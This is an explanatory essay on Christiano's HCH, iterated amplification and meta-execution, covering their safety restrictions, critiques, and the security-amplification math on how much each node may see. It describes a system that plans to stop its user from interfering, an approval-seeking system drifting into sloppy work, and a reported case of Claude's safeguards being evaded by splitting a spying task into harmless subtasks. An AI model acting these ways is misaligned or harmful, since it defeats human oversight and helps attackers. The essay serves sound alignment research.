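# The safety restrictions of HCH and what language-model pipelines kept of them

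## What is HCH, and which of its rules were there for safety?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a theoretical model of how a person could answer very hard questions with the help of copies of themselves. The person receives a question, hands smaller questions to copies who can do the same, and combines the replies. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed HCH in January 2016 as a target for AI training. It describes what a trustworthy question-answering system should say, which engineers could then try to approximate with machine learning. Today's language-model systems resemble HCH in outline because they also split large tasks among many workers. But HCH also restricted what each worker may be and may see, and much of the argument that it would be safe depended on those restrictions.

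### The definition and a small tree

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of the 2016 text, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Consulting it therefore amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to state "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and he called it an inaccessible ideal, since nobody can run endless perfect copies.

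Because HCH is defined in terms of itself, the definition can fail to determine what HCH outputs. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, for example, no copy ever answers one. In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver suggested avoiding this by answering what you can and splitting the rest into smaller questions. Another reader, cousin_it, raised a worse possibility, an answer so persuasive that whoever reads it repeats it. Such an answer would reproduce itself at every level and still satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition has several solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

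*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that tried out such schemes with human workers, uses the example of 351 × 5019, for which the tree does end. Each worker has 15 minutes. The one at the top might ask three copies of herself for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. The copy who gets 300 × 5019 asks another for 3 × 5019, receives 15,057, appends two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The other two return 250,950 and 5,019, and the worker at the top adds the three numbers and replies 1,761,669. Every person in the tree is a node: she receives a question, may ask sub-questions, and returns an answer. The node who worked out 3 × 5019 never learned what the number was for. If she had returned 15,075 by mistake, the worker at the top could have given a wrong total without any sign of the error.

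Christiano guessed that such a tree, with ten levels, ten questions per node and a day of thought at each node, could achieve something like going from no calculus to general relativity. His guess assumed that the nodes also had pointers (labels that let a node pass on or ask about a piece of content without seeing it). A tree of that size holds about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. cousin_it doubted Christiano's guess because a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

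HCH has a weak and a strong version. In weak HCH, a node can only ask and answer questions. In strong HCH, nodes can also exchange messages and pointers to other nodes, so a node can return to one it consulted earlier or refer another node to it. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, adds a shared external memory, where a tree of people who know no calculus could accumulate the knowledge they need to build a rocket. Ought describes strong HCH without that memory and gives a reason to be wary of adding it. As long as a node affects the rest of the tree only through the node that asked, it should simply return whatever helps the asker most. Once it can alter something that distant nodes will read, it is much less clear what good behaviour would be. Zhu reports that most people used "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano by then meant the strong one.

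### From the ideal to a trained model

The 2016 post already listed things one could build in place of the ideal. A prediction algorithm, for example, could predict what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm's predictions. Iterated amplification turns the idea into a training procedure, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out and tested. A human expert H works with several copies of a model X. H takes a question, puts a few sub-questions to X, and writes an answer with the help of the replies; the name for this team is Amplify^H(X). X then learns to produce the team's answer on its own in a single step. That step is distillation: it replaces a slow group of workers with one fast model that imitates it. The better X joins the team, the team improves, and the loop repeats. Schematically,

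X_{n+1} ≈ Amplify^H(X_n),

and HCH is the point at which another round would change nothing, X = Amplify^H(X). At the start X answers at random and the human does everything alone. If all goes well, the end product approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

HCH is the ideal that the trained model is meant to approximate. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the tree's decomposition of the task, and that the finished model may solve the task in a totally different way. They consider this an advantage, since splitting a problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient than treating it whole.

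Their experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64 points. X learned these almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Depending on the problem, it needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. But a fixed program did the splitting in place of the human, and the three researchers say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

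### Four restrictions

Some of the rules of HCH only make the model coherent or workable and have no bearing on whether the nodes behave well. Questions have to get smaller, or the tree never ends. Sub-answers arrive immediately, because otherwise the worker at the top would run out of time waiting for them. Ought adds a budget that caps the number of calls.

Four other rules were there for safety. First, each node sees only a small amount of text, because a long enough input could contain an argument, threat or trick that corrupts a well-meaning worker. Second, every node is a human, which excludes workers whose aims nobody understands. Third, Christiano's meta-execution scheme protects against hostile text by having nodes process a text through pointers to its parts, so that no one has to read the whole of something that might corrupt its reader. Fourth, people can read every intermediate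 step, so that a bad plan cannot form unseen.

The 2016 definition of HCH includes only one of these restrictions, that there is a human at every node. The others came from work on how to build something like HCH, and safety was not always the only motive. Christiano and colleagues let H look at small parts of a document because a hundred pages are too much for a person to take in. Ought introduces pointers with the problem of sorting a list of a million items, which is too long to give to any worker. For a while, the same design was both convenient and safer. But Christiano had already written in 2016 that the more guarded the human is, the less capable the system is, though it is also more likely to reflect that human's interests.

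### The safety case in five premises

All this is meant to preserve corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in effective control. This covers much more than obeying an off-switch. He prefers corrigibility to giving a system exactly the right values because he expects corrigibility to be self-correcting. An agent with only a rough idea of what its overseers want can still tell that they would like it to understand them better, so a group whose values drift a little as it grows should keep trying to correct the drift. He describes corrigibility as a broad basin, meaning that a system that starts out corrigible enough will become more so.

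Others doubt that corrigibility has a basin of attraction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that there is none around corrigibility in the original sense of the term, which instead gives engineers the chance to keep fixing the system's other properties. Chi Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, describes a case in which a system drifts away from corrigibility. The system wants approval and finds that slightly sloppy work earns more of it by being more efficient, so over time it becomes less and less careful.

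Christiano made the argument for HCH's safety across several posts, and readers such as Zhu and Nguyen filled in more of it. The list below is a reconstruction of the argument and uses "cooperative" to mean "corrigible".

1. A node behaves cooperatively on the small inputs it sees.
2. Large tasks can break down into such inputs without losing the ability they call for.
3. A group of cooperative nodes is itself cooperative.
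4. The messages between nodes are the whole computation, and people can read them.
5. The distilled model behaves as the tree does.

Three of the restrictions support premise 1. A sensible human is fairly predictable on ordinary questions, bounded context keeps the questions ordinary, and meta-execution tries to extend this predictability to texts that are far from ordinary. This relies on an assumption, which Nguyen spells out, that the inputs that make the system fail completely are rare and complex. The hope is that an input with very little information in it will therefore never be one of them. The strictest version of the idea is the "low-bandwidth overseer", a node limited to a small fixed set of possible inputs.

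None of the restrictions supports premise 2, and bounded context and meta-execution make it harder to satisfy. The case for it depends on how much an ordinary mind could do with enough time. Zhu estimates this for Fermat's last theorem. If someone with an IQ of 180 could prove it from arithmetic alone in 2,000 years, and every 20 points fewer multiply the time by 100, someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years. Each of these numbers is a guess. The estimate also assumes one mind that never loses its train of thought, whereas in HCH one copy has to pass partial progress to the next in writing, and the argument requires that nothing important is lost. Nguyen suspects that some tasks require a single agent to go through all the material, and names poetry and mathematical proof as likely cases. Proof is an odd choice, since Vaniver's own illustration of HCH was copies of Hugh splitting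 a conjecture into lemmas. Translation looks harder for HCH. By Zhu's account, Christiano more or less conceded that at some point one probably has to rely on brute statistical regularities that nobody can break down further.

Premise 3, that cooperative nodes make a cooperative group, drew the sharpest criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) argues that many not-so-bright agents could produce a powerful understanding only by running, in effect, the code of an artificial general intelligence that none of them understands. Nguyen presents the problem as a dilemma. The nodes are only human, so any greater intelligence must come from how they interact, and interactions strong enough to produce it may also be strong enough to make an uncooperative group out of cooperative nodes. Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system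 is aligned because its neurons are. He said misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, and he planned to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat.

That leaves open whether everyday delegation already adds such pressures, but in an example from Zhu, it does. An operator wants more revenue for YouTube. One group of agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, achieves this by counting each one three times. None of them intends any harm. Human nodes help somewhat, since people would understand and approve each split. Readable steps help more, since an overseer who had both groups' messages could spot the mistake. Bounded context makes the problem worse, because the agents who counted the views lacked the information that would have stopped them. Ought worried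 about failures like this, which no node can see because no node sees the whole task, and suggested a command that would let workers inspect the whole tree as data.

Requiring readable intermediate steps is almost the same as premise 4, but premise 4 also depends partly on bounded context. A worker's messages don't include everything she thinks, and Ought treats her brain as a black box. Giving her a short question and only 15 minutes limits how much unseen reasoning she can do.

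The restrictions stop applying at premise 5, because they govern the tree and training discards it. Zhu notes that the distilled agents have no HCH-like limits on how they think. Instead, the amplified group, which is stronger than the model it trains, audits some of the model's actions at random during training, demanding a thorough justification and penalising anything subversive. Zhu says that most of the assurance comes from this sort of supervision and little from imitation. The supervision requires a way to tell what a neural network is computing, which Zhu lists among the agenda's open problems.

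### A present-day pipeline

A pipeline is a language-model system that splits a task among several model calls and combines the results. Suppose a medical researcher asks for possible treatments for a disease. One model call, called the orchestrator, divides the work and writes instructions for other calls, called subagents. One subagent looks for relevant studies and another extracts the findings. Each subagent works from the text in its own input window, called its context, and sends back a report. The orchestrator then uses the reports to write the answer or order more work. This example adapts one from the AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The textbook presents task-splitting as one of the most common ways to implement amplification.

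Some pipelines also give the workers shared notes. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises an August 2025 study by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents planned trips under many constraints, with a shared notebook and an orchestrator that steered their conversation. Agents with both passed 25 percent of the tasks, compared with 7.5 percent for a single agent. The notebook alone helped more than the orchestrator alone.

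Unlike in HCH, the nodes here are models, and a subagent often reads a whole web page or document. The notebook is the shared memory of Zhu's strong HCH, the feature that Ought left out. The pipeline has one advantage. It splits tasks while it is in use, so nobody has to trust that a distilled model still behaves like a tree that no longer exists. However, each node is itself a trained model, and the messages do not show everything that happens inside it.

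Describing such a system as HCH with the safety rules dropped is fair to researchers who once worked on amplification under these restrictions and later stopped imposing them. It is misleading for pipeline builders in general, because many of them never set out to implement HCH. They split tasks to get better results, such as the fewer invented details and more trips meeting the constraints that Meiklejohn reports for the notebook. A team with that aim never had a rule against letting a subagent read a whole web page.

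## How can a group act on a text that none of its members reads?

Christiano had such a rule, and in 2016 he described meta-execution as a way to work under it. He hoped meta-execution would make a group of nodes more capable than its members and harder to trick, but he wasn't sure it could work at all.

### Messages, pointers and moves

The nodes exchange messages, which are pieces of text that may contain pointers to other messages or to nodes. With the pointers in capitals, a message might read, "What is the smallest number in the list that starts with GREEN and continues with PURPLE?" GREEN points to a number, and PURPLE points to the rest of the list, which is also written as a first item and a remainder. One line of text can therefore stand for a list of a million items.

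The group starts with a single message: "What should an agent in state RED do after receiving input BLUE?" RED points to the system's existing memory, and BLUE points to the new text. The nodes work out how an agent should respond to the new text, so none of them has to respond to it directly, and most can do their share without opening BLUE.

A node that receives a message has four moves:

- look at something, by opening a pointer and reading the text behind it;
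- spawn a new node, and get a pointer to it;
- send a message to a node and read the answer;
- reply to whoever sent the original message, which ends the node's own work.

The first node's reply determines what the whole system does. That reply may consist mostly of pointers, so the system has to convert it into ordinary output by asking more small questions. It asks for the first character of the reply and for what remains without it. For a character, it asks for the code number, and for a number, it asks whether it is zero and whether it is even. These questions eventually reduce to yes-or-no questions, and if a node answers one with anything else, the system can ask again.

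Nothing in the tree changes. To sort the list that PURPLE points to, a node builds a new list and returns a pointer to it, say BLACK, while PURPLE still points to the unsorted list. The nodes, which Christiano assumes are software that can be copied and stored, don't change either. When a node answers a question, the system keeps the original node and adds a second version that remembers the exchange. Others can then consult either version.

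Christiano's reason for this is that nobody clearly knows when it is right to alter something that distant nodes will read. Ought left out shared memory for a similar reason. If nothing can change, a node that an attacker has compromised can do harm only through the messages it sends.

A budget ensures that the work ends. The first node might start with a billion operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation. The sender also gives the recipient part of its remaining budget with each message, and the recipient can return whatever is left. If the first node gives ten helpers 50 million operations each, it keeps just under half of what it had. A node with nothing left must reply at once, though it may reply that it ran out and needs more.

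### One sentence on its way through the tree

Suppose the new text is "Anna is not playing solitaire", and the group must find out whether it reports someone playing a game. Christiano sketched how nodes could parse a sentence like this. Here is how the parsing might go, with the gaps in his sketch filled in.

1. The first node leaves BLUE closed and asks a new node for the words in it.
2. That node and its helpers take the characters off one at a time and cut the string at the spaces. Each word goes to a separate node, so one node has seen "Anna", another "not" and another "solitaire". The first node gets back a list of five pointers, one to each of these word-holders.
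3. Another node works out the grammar by questioning the word-holders. Is your word a name? Is it a verb? Does it deny something? From the answers it builds a nested description. The sentence is the assertion that WHO has the property P. Behind P is the text "does not have the property Q", behind Q is "is currently doing ACTION", and behind ACTION is "playing THING".
4. A node that sees only "playing THING" asks the holder of "solitaire" whether its word names a game, and reports that ACTION is playing a game. A different node reports that P denies Q. The first node concludes that the text does not report anyone playing a game.

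The group has understood the sentence even though no node has seen more than one word of it. (Some defences in today's agents rely on a similar separation.) But the group's answer depends heavily on how the nodes split the work. One critic compared meta-execution to programming, because whoever breaks a task into subtasks can make a mistake. If the grammar node loses the "not", the group gets the opposite answer, even if every other node does its job. The other nodes can't notice the error, because none of them has the full sentence to check the answer against.

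Christiano implemented the scheme in working code, with a demo in which a person could act as a node. He had also spent part of a summer testing meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. The project left him more optimistic about meta-execution but unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming soon.

### Chance failures and attacks

A group of nodes can fail by chance or because someone makes it fail, and the remedies differ. To illustrate chance failure, Christiano supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If several copies of him work together, two are very unlikely to feel the urge at the same time, so the others can outvote the one who does. Combining nodes so that the group fails by chance less often than any one of them is called reliability amplification.

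The arithmetic is encouraging. Take three nodes that each err 1 percent of the time, independently of each other, and let the majority decide. The group errs only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percent. If three such groups vote among themselves, the error falls to roughly one in four million. The nodes have to be fairly good to begin with, however. With three nodes that each err 60 percent of the time, the majority errs about 65 percent of the time, so voting makes matters worse.

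The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and an attack removes that independence. If a clever argument can persuade one copy of Christiano to sabotage the project, it will persuade ten copies. Three nodes that read the same hostile text fail together and vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Security amplification is an attempt to combine nodes into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

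Honest mistakes can have the same structure. Christiano offered a $10,000 prize for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and one entrant argued that voting removes only errors that a well-meaning node could recognise. Every copy shares a hidden error, and each round of amplification spreads it through thousands more copies in new forms.

Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input on which the system behaves badly. He later proposed a measure of query complexity to make this more precise. He wants each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty. If finding an attack takes one day at the start, it takes about a million days after twenty rounds that each double the effort, but only three weeks after twenty rounds that each add a day.

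Repeating the process requires distillation, because amplification is slow. Christiano imagines a node that answers in a second and a more secure group that takes a day to do the same job. If a second round used that group in place of each node, one answer would need more than 230 years of computation. With distillation after each round, the process can remove weaknesses that came from the human at the start. Distillation can also introduce new weaknesses, which Christiano left as a separate problem.

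This matters even without a human attacker. If a training process searches hard for whatever earns a person's approval, it will probably find inputs on which that person's judgement fails, and a model that imitates the person well will fail on the same inputs. Christiano hoped that a secure group could supply the approval instead, so that engineers could search very widely without running into such inputs.

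Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano about the proposal at length, knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove that it is secure, or find the holes before the attacker does. A proof would need a formal statement of how clever the attacker is allowed to be, which is hard to write. Finding the holes first doesn't work against an attacker who is even slightly smarter than the defenders. Security amplification would be a third way, if it worked, because it is meant to make the holes harder to reach without anyone having to find them.

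Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. He was looking for an obstruction, meaning a type of weakness that would be about as easy to exploit after a round of meta-execution as before it.

### A magic phrase

Suppose a node fails badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. Christiano doesn't accept relying on the group to discover the flaw and guard against it. A clever enough group might eventually do so, but he requires the method to work for nodes of modest ability that face attackers smarter than themselves.

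None of the nodes that parsed Anna's sentence saw the three words together, so the simplest form of the attack fails. Christiano then considers a harder case, in which a node fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. A node that receives the sentence letter by letter might read "not playing so" safely, then imagine how the sentence could end and think of "solitaire". This is less likely if each node receives a single word, since the node that gets "solitaire" has no particular reason to think of "not playing". But nodes also write to each other in their own words. A node that learns that someone isn't doing ACTION, and that ACTION is playing a card game for one person, could easily guess the phrase.

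If the nodes always phrase things the same way, an attacker who knows them well can look for innocent text that leads one of them to write the magic phrase. This is why Christiano wants the nodes to act partly at random. The attacker would then have to create a situation in which the nodes will probably write the phrase even though they choose at random among many wordings, and Christiano expects that to be quite a bit harder.

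Randomness also allows voting to correct some of the failures. If a hostile text brings out the phrase in one run out of a hundred, the failures in separate runs are independent, and a majority vote among three runs lowers the rate to 0.03 percent. The vote doesn't help against a text that works every time. The scheme therefore only has to stop attacks that succeed with substantial probability, and voting can handle the rarer failures. Some of these are likely, because a long computation gives even a rare phrase many chances to turn up.

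Christiano's reply covers only unusual phrases. If a node failed on the words "one more", randomness would not help, and he would regard such a node as too insecure to start from. The reply is plausible for unusual phrases, though he did not test it. He also answered the complaint that parsing a long letter word by word takes an absurd amount of work. The nodes can first split the letter into sentences, and a later round can make the handling of sentences safer by splitting them into words.

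Another entrant in the prize contest thought this kind of defence protects the wrong thing. Meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that nodes following its rules can carry out any computation a computer can. An attacker might therefore write a text that makes the group run a program of the attacker's choosing while every node does something harmless. The entrant compared this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique in which the attacker strings together fragments of code already in the victim's program instead of adding new code. Small views could make the problem worse, because the group would find it harder to notice that the text as a whole is a program. The entrant granted that even if a scheme can run any program, a particular group using it may not be willing to run whatever arrives. A careful clerk, for example, could run any program by hand and still refuse to take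 orders from it. But the clerk can refuse because they see what the program is doing, and it isn't clear that anyone in meta-execution would.

### An argument that persuades too well

Splitting a text into words does not protect against a bad argument, because someone eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano assumes that hearing a human argument usually makes a node's beliefs more accurate. He worries that some arguments from minds more powerful than ours might persuade people without giving them any good reason. In the extreme case, such an argument could exist for almost any conclusion.

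He proposes judging arguments in outline. For example, a letter might urge a hospital to switch off an alarm tonight because the alarm slows down the staff and delays kill patients. The letter's frightening description of the ward may sway a node that reads it. A node in meta-execution might not see that description, only the question of whether CONCLUSION follows from A and B. It could ask other nodes whether A and B mention any benefits of the thing that CONCLUSION would remove. If they reply that A and B mention only drawbacks, it could answer that the conclusion doesn't follow.

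By Christiano's test, something is wrong with an evaluation if you would not think it should have persuaded you once you fully understood how it went. He reasons that if you are told in advance that you will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly, and end up believing X, you might as well believe X now. A node can apply the test by looking at a record of the steps, such as "I accepted CONCLUSION because of A and B", and asking whether it was right to be convinced.

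If the record of a bad argument looks fine, a single step may contain a trick. The group can then split that step further, just as it split sentences into words. The other, more serious possibility is that the outline itself is misleading. An attacker might find an argument that convinces a node and whose evaluation also looks convincing in outline, as does the evaluation of that evaluation, and so on at every level. This would be a fixed point, like the self-repeating answer that cousin_it described for HCH. Further rounds of amplification would then stop helping, because attacking the group would never be harder than finding this one argument.

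Christiano could not think of a plausible example, though he allowed that a plainly wrong argument might have this property. He was also unsure whether to call such an argument unreasonable, since it would convince people for reasons they endorse on reflection. An ordinary shared mistake seems to fit the description. Suppose everyone in the tree believes that a method which has worked for ten years must be safe. They will accept an argument that relies on this belief, and they will still approve of their decision when they review the record. An attacker who knows about the belief can exploit it, even if it may be fair to call the mistake an honest one.

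A critic made a similar point about a similar scheme, in which many short-lived copies of one person pass their work along. One copy might have a false philosophical insight and pass it on to the others. Averaging over many runs will remove mistakes that happen by chance, but not those that arise because the person tends towards certain bad lines of argument, or acquires such a tendency from living in so strange a setting.

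Christiano expected a more basic failure. He thought it much more likely that people would be unable to judge arguments in outline at all and would have to go back to reading them directly, without this defence.

### An intuition that misfires

Splitting has to stop somewhere. A person may be able to answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to explain how. Most of these answers may be sound, but a few may be wildly wrong. In Christiano's example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture makes a person panic and give an irrational answer. An attacker could build a case in which everything depends on that one answer.

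No one can inspect the intuition directly, so Christiano instead changes how the group asks questions and uses the responses. The group can ask many versions of the question with randomly varied details, which helps if a particular wording causes the problem. It can examine an outline of the question for signs that intuition is unreliable there, and compare responses across similar cases. It can also treat the response as one piece of evidence among others. If a thought experiment makes a node feel that some action is extraordinarily important, the group learns that such a thought experiment exists, which is some evidence but not conclusive.

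These are sensible precautions against a question that catches a node off guard. They help much less if the intuition itself is wrong, because it then produces the same wrong answer in every version, and comparing the versions makes it look more reliable. Christiano again responds that if a reaction passes all of these tests, it is unclear why one would call it a vulnerability. He added that it was "not obvious that we should rest comfortably at this point". For both intuitions and arguments, he ends up measuring security by what the same people would approve of after careful thought. That standard is reasonable for people who trust their own reflection, but it doesn't protect them from errors they would still make after reflecting.

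He thought that experiments could settle much of this without waiting for powerful AI, because a person can easily play the part of a node. Researchers could check whether people judge arguments in outline at least as well as they judge them directly. They could also pick a simple idea and test whether a person playing a node can make decisions without ever encountering it, even when someone else is trying to convey it. He warned that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made anything more secure.

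### Cooperative nodes in an uncooperative group

The attacks described so far target individual nodes, but Christiano knew that a group can also go wrong when every node behaves well. One danger he named is that some ideas and habits spread through a large group better than others, and the ones that spread best might start to act like agents with their own aims. He expected security and reliability amplification could deal with this, since they apply to groups as well as individuals, but he called the matter complicated and confusing and said the tools for analysing it were missing.

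The other danger is a system that resists its user, which can result from two questions that each look harmless. A node asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The description is only a guess about a person, but whoever answers the second question treats it as the thing to maximise. This can easily lead to a plan that includes making sure "this meddlesome human" can't interfere. Pointers make the problem easier to miss, because a node that sees only "What is best according to VALUES?" may not know that VALUES stands for a guess.

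In discussion with Wei Dai and another reader, Christiano suggested a different question, "Given my best guess about what the user values, what should I do?" A node that answers this will see why it should check with the user first and leave the user able to object. The other reader asked whether the original question would be acceptable with a better model of the user or a milder form of optimisation. Christiano said that the original question would never be reliably safe, because it is just not a good question to ask.

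Wei Dai had misread the example because he assumed that a description of someone's values would include how uncertain it was, and he guessed that more than 80 percent of readers were confused too. If readers who study such questions can't easily tell the safe wording from the dangerous one, a node with a few minutes and a few lines of text may not be able to either. Christiano conceded that the people in the tree would have to do more than be sensible. They would have to understand what kind of optimisation makes a system uncooperative, and he said he didn't know exactly what they should do. He thought a very paranoid person might get by, but he was counting on progress in the theory.

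Something related has since happened in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that a hacking group got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude by having it split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude subagents then carried out.

### What Christiano took back

Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He gave no reason. The most likely one appears in his later work on the same problem, where he discusses translation, an ability that people can't fully break into pieces. If no translator is allowed to look at a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the group may know no French at all and be able to do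 no better than suggest a dictionary.

The example came from Wei Dai. Christiano responded that he would keep splitting tasks, accept the loss, and hope that the group could recover what it needed from outside sources, including human experts. If this is what the note refers to, he gave up the claim that meta-execution is enough by itself. That would have little bearing on whether splitting makes a group harder to attack.

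Small pieces protect the nodes but take away some of the group's abilities, while larger pieces preserve those abilities but expose the nodes to more of a hostile text. This tradeoff shows why the scheme was hard to pin down. Yudkowsky had complained of a similar problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano's replies would answer part of an objection in a way that seemed to make other difficulties worse, and Yudkowsky could see no single set of choices under which the whole scheme worked.

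Discussion of the two ideas then nearly stopped. A reader of the proposal searched the forum LessWrong, found one passing reference in three years, and asked why hardly anyone mentioned security amplification or meta-execution any more. The reader suggested that people might no longer think the problem important, that it might be too hard, or that there might be too few researchers for too many approaches. The only reply said that these approaches sounded like "build a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents", and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. The replier was giving a personal view and didn't claim to know why others had lost interest. Christiano agreed with the general point and had told Wei Dai that a giant organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. He had hoped to find some further property that a group would keep as it grew, but he didn't yet know what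 it was.

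## How little must each node see for the group to be harder to attack than its members?

Christiano later tried to quantify how small the pieces have to be. Assuming there is some way to measure a question's complexity, k_A is the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack on a single node, and k_0 is the level at which questions become too simple to split further. Christiano hopes that k_0 is lower than k_A. If it is, the group can keep splitting any question at or above k_A until every piece is below k_A, and then no node sees anything complex enough to be an attack.

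An attack on the whole group must therefore be more complex than k_A. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and Christiano hopes that after enough rounds the simplest remaining attack will be too complex for anyone to find.

Meta-execution would split the questions. The argument also requires a suitable measure of complexity, and reasons to think that questions above k_0 always split into strictly simpler ones and that the questions at the bottom are safe. Like the rest of the scheme, it assumes that a group of cooperative nodes is itself cooperative.

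### Complexity as improbability

A short text can still be dangerous. The imaginary node, for example, failed on the phrase "not playing solitaire". Christiano therefore measures complexity by how unlikely a question is to come up when nobody is trying to do harm, rather than by its length.

Imagine asking him for a random question. He might type a random string, or think of an event in his life and ask something about it. He might divide all possible questions into branches and flip coins to choose among them. Any strategy is allowed as long as it isn't actively evil. Half the time, he uses one particular strategy: he picks a random question, imagines answering it with a group, and picks one of the sub-questions that come up. If µ(Q) is the probability that this whole process produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

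k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. A question that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. Constructing a 60-bit question is equivalent to sorting through a billion billion random ones.

Nodes act partly at random, so Christiano extends the measure to a source that produces each question Q with probability η(Q). The complexity of the source is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions. This is roughly the logarithm of the number of ordinary questions you would have to draw to get one that could pass for a question from the source. If the source produces a certain question a quarter of the time, and that question normally comes up once in a million draws, its complexity is at least 17.9 bits.

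Christiano wrote that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use". He thought a better one would depend on the network linking questions to their sub-questions, in which any small set of questions should have many links leading out of it. Otherwise, presumably, an attacker could keep the group inside a small cluster of strange questions that lead only to each other. Nobody can calculate µ for a real question, so the measure is more useful for reasoning about the scheme than for screening texts.

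### Five bits per sub-question

Take the sub-question "When did [a] happen?" It could come up while a group works out whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Call the possible parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that each of them splits into N sub-questions. Christiano's process picks a sub-question half the time. When it does, it picks the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then our sub-question Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding up all the parents gives

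µ(Q′) ≥ ½ × (1/N) × [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] = Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). This is guaranteed when

µ(Q) / Σµ(Qᵢ) < 1 / 2N.

The left side is the probability that someone who saw only Q′ would assign to Q being its source. With 16 sub-questions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so this probability must be below one in 32. Each sub-question must therefore omit about 5 bits of information about the original question.

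If 32 parents are equally likely, the calculation only guarantees that the sub-question is no more complex than its parent. With 1,024 parents, the sub-question is at least 5 bits simpler. With four, it could be up to 3 bits more complex. The requirement also grows with the number of sub-questions, from 2 bits for two sub-questions to about 11 bits for a thousand.

The condition is stricter than necessary, because many sub-questions are common in their own right. People ask what 3 × 5 is for many reasons, and the process could produce that question without going through any parent.

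However, the condition does not measure how much simpler the pieces get. Suppose [a] is a long hostile text with a complexity of 300 bits. "When did [a] happen?" has many possible parents, so it meets the condition, but a node that reads it still reads the entire attack. The group has to split the text as well as the question, which is why Christiano needs pointers that let a node pass [a] along without reading it.

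### How many questions could anyone check?

To estimate where attacks begin, Christiano asked how many random questions a tester would have to try on a person before finding an attack. The person he imagined was a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had been briefed on every problem anyone could think of. At one question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week, a tester would try about 200,000 a year, so ten testers would try two million.

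At that rate, ten testers would need 50 years for 100 million questions. Christiano still considered such a test easy, because testers can concentrate on questions that look suspicious. He guessed that a little selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would cut the time to between three weeks and five years. He would be surprised if the testers found an attack on a careful overseer, and if they did, he expected to be able to strengthen the overseer against it.

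He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where in between attacks would start.

The lower figure is better supported because people could check it, although Christiano only proposed the search. The higher figure is pure intuition. Ten testers would need 5 × 10²³ years to try 10³⁰ questions, and even clever selection of questions would not make that feasible. Both figures are estimates for a well-briefed human. The simplest attack on a language model could be at a quite different level, and someone would have to measure it separately.

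### From questions to words

William Saunders, who took part in these discussions, noticed that people talking about Christiano's scheme had two different workers in mind, which he called high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input and the results of her delegated tasks as that time allows. Her main qualification is that she is trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer can process only inputs from a finite set, including both the original question and the answers from other nodes, though she can pass on information without looking at it.

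Saunders converted Christiano's two figures into amounts of material:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

Saunders counts possible inputs, whereas Christiano counts random draws. If a node accepts only questions that each have at least a 1 in 10⁸ chance of coming up in a draw, it can accept at most 10⁸ questions, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. But a small set of inputs can still include very improbable ones. A set of a hundred might include a threat so well crafted that nobody would come across it in 10³⁰ draws, which would make it very complex by Christiano's measure.

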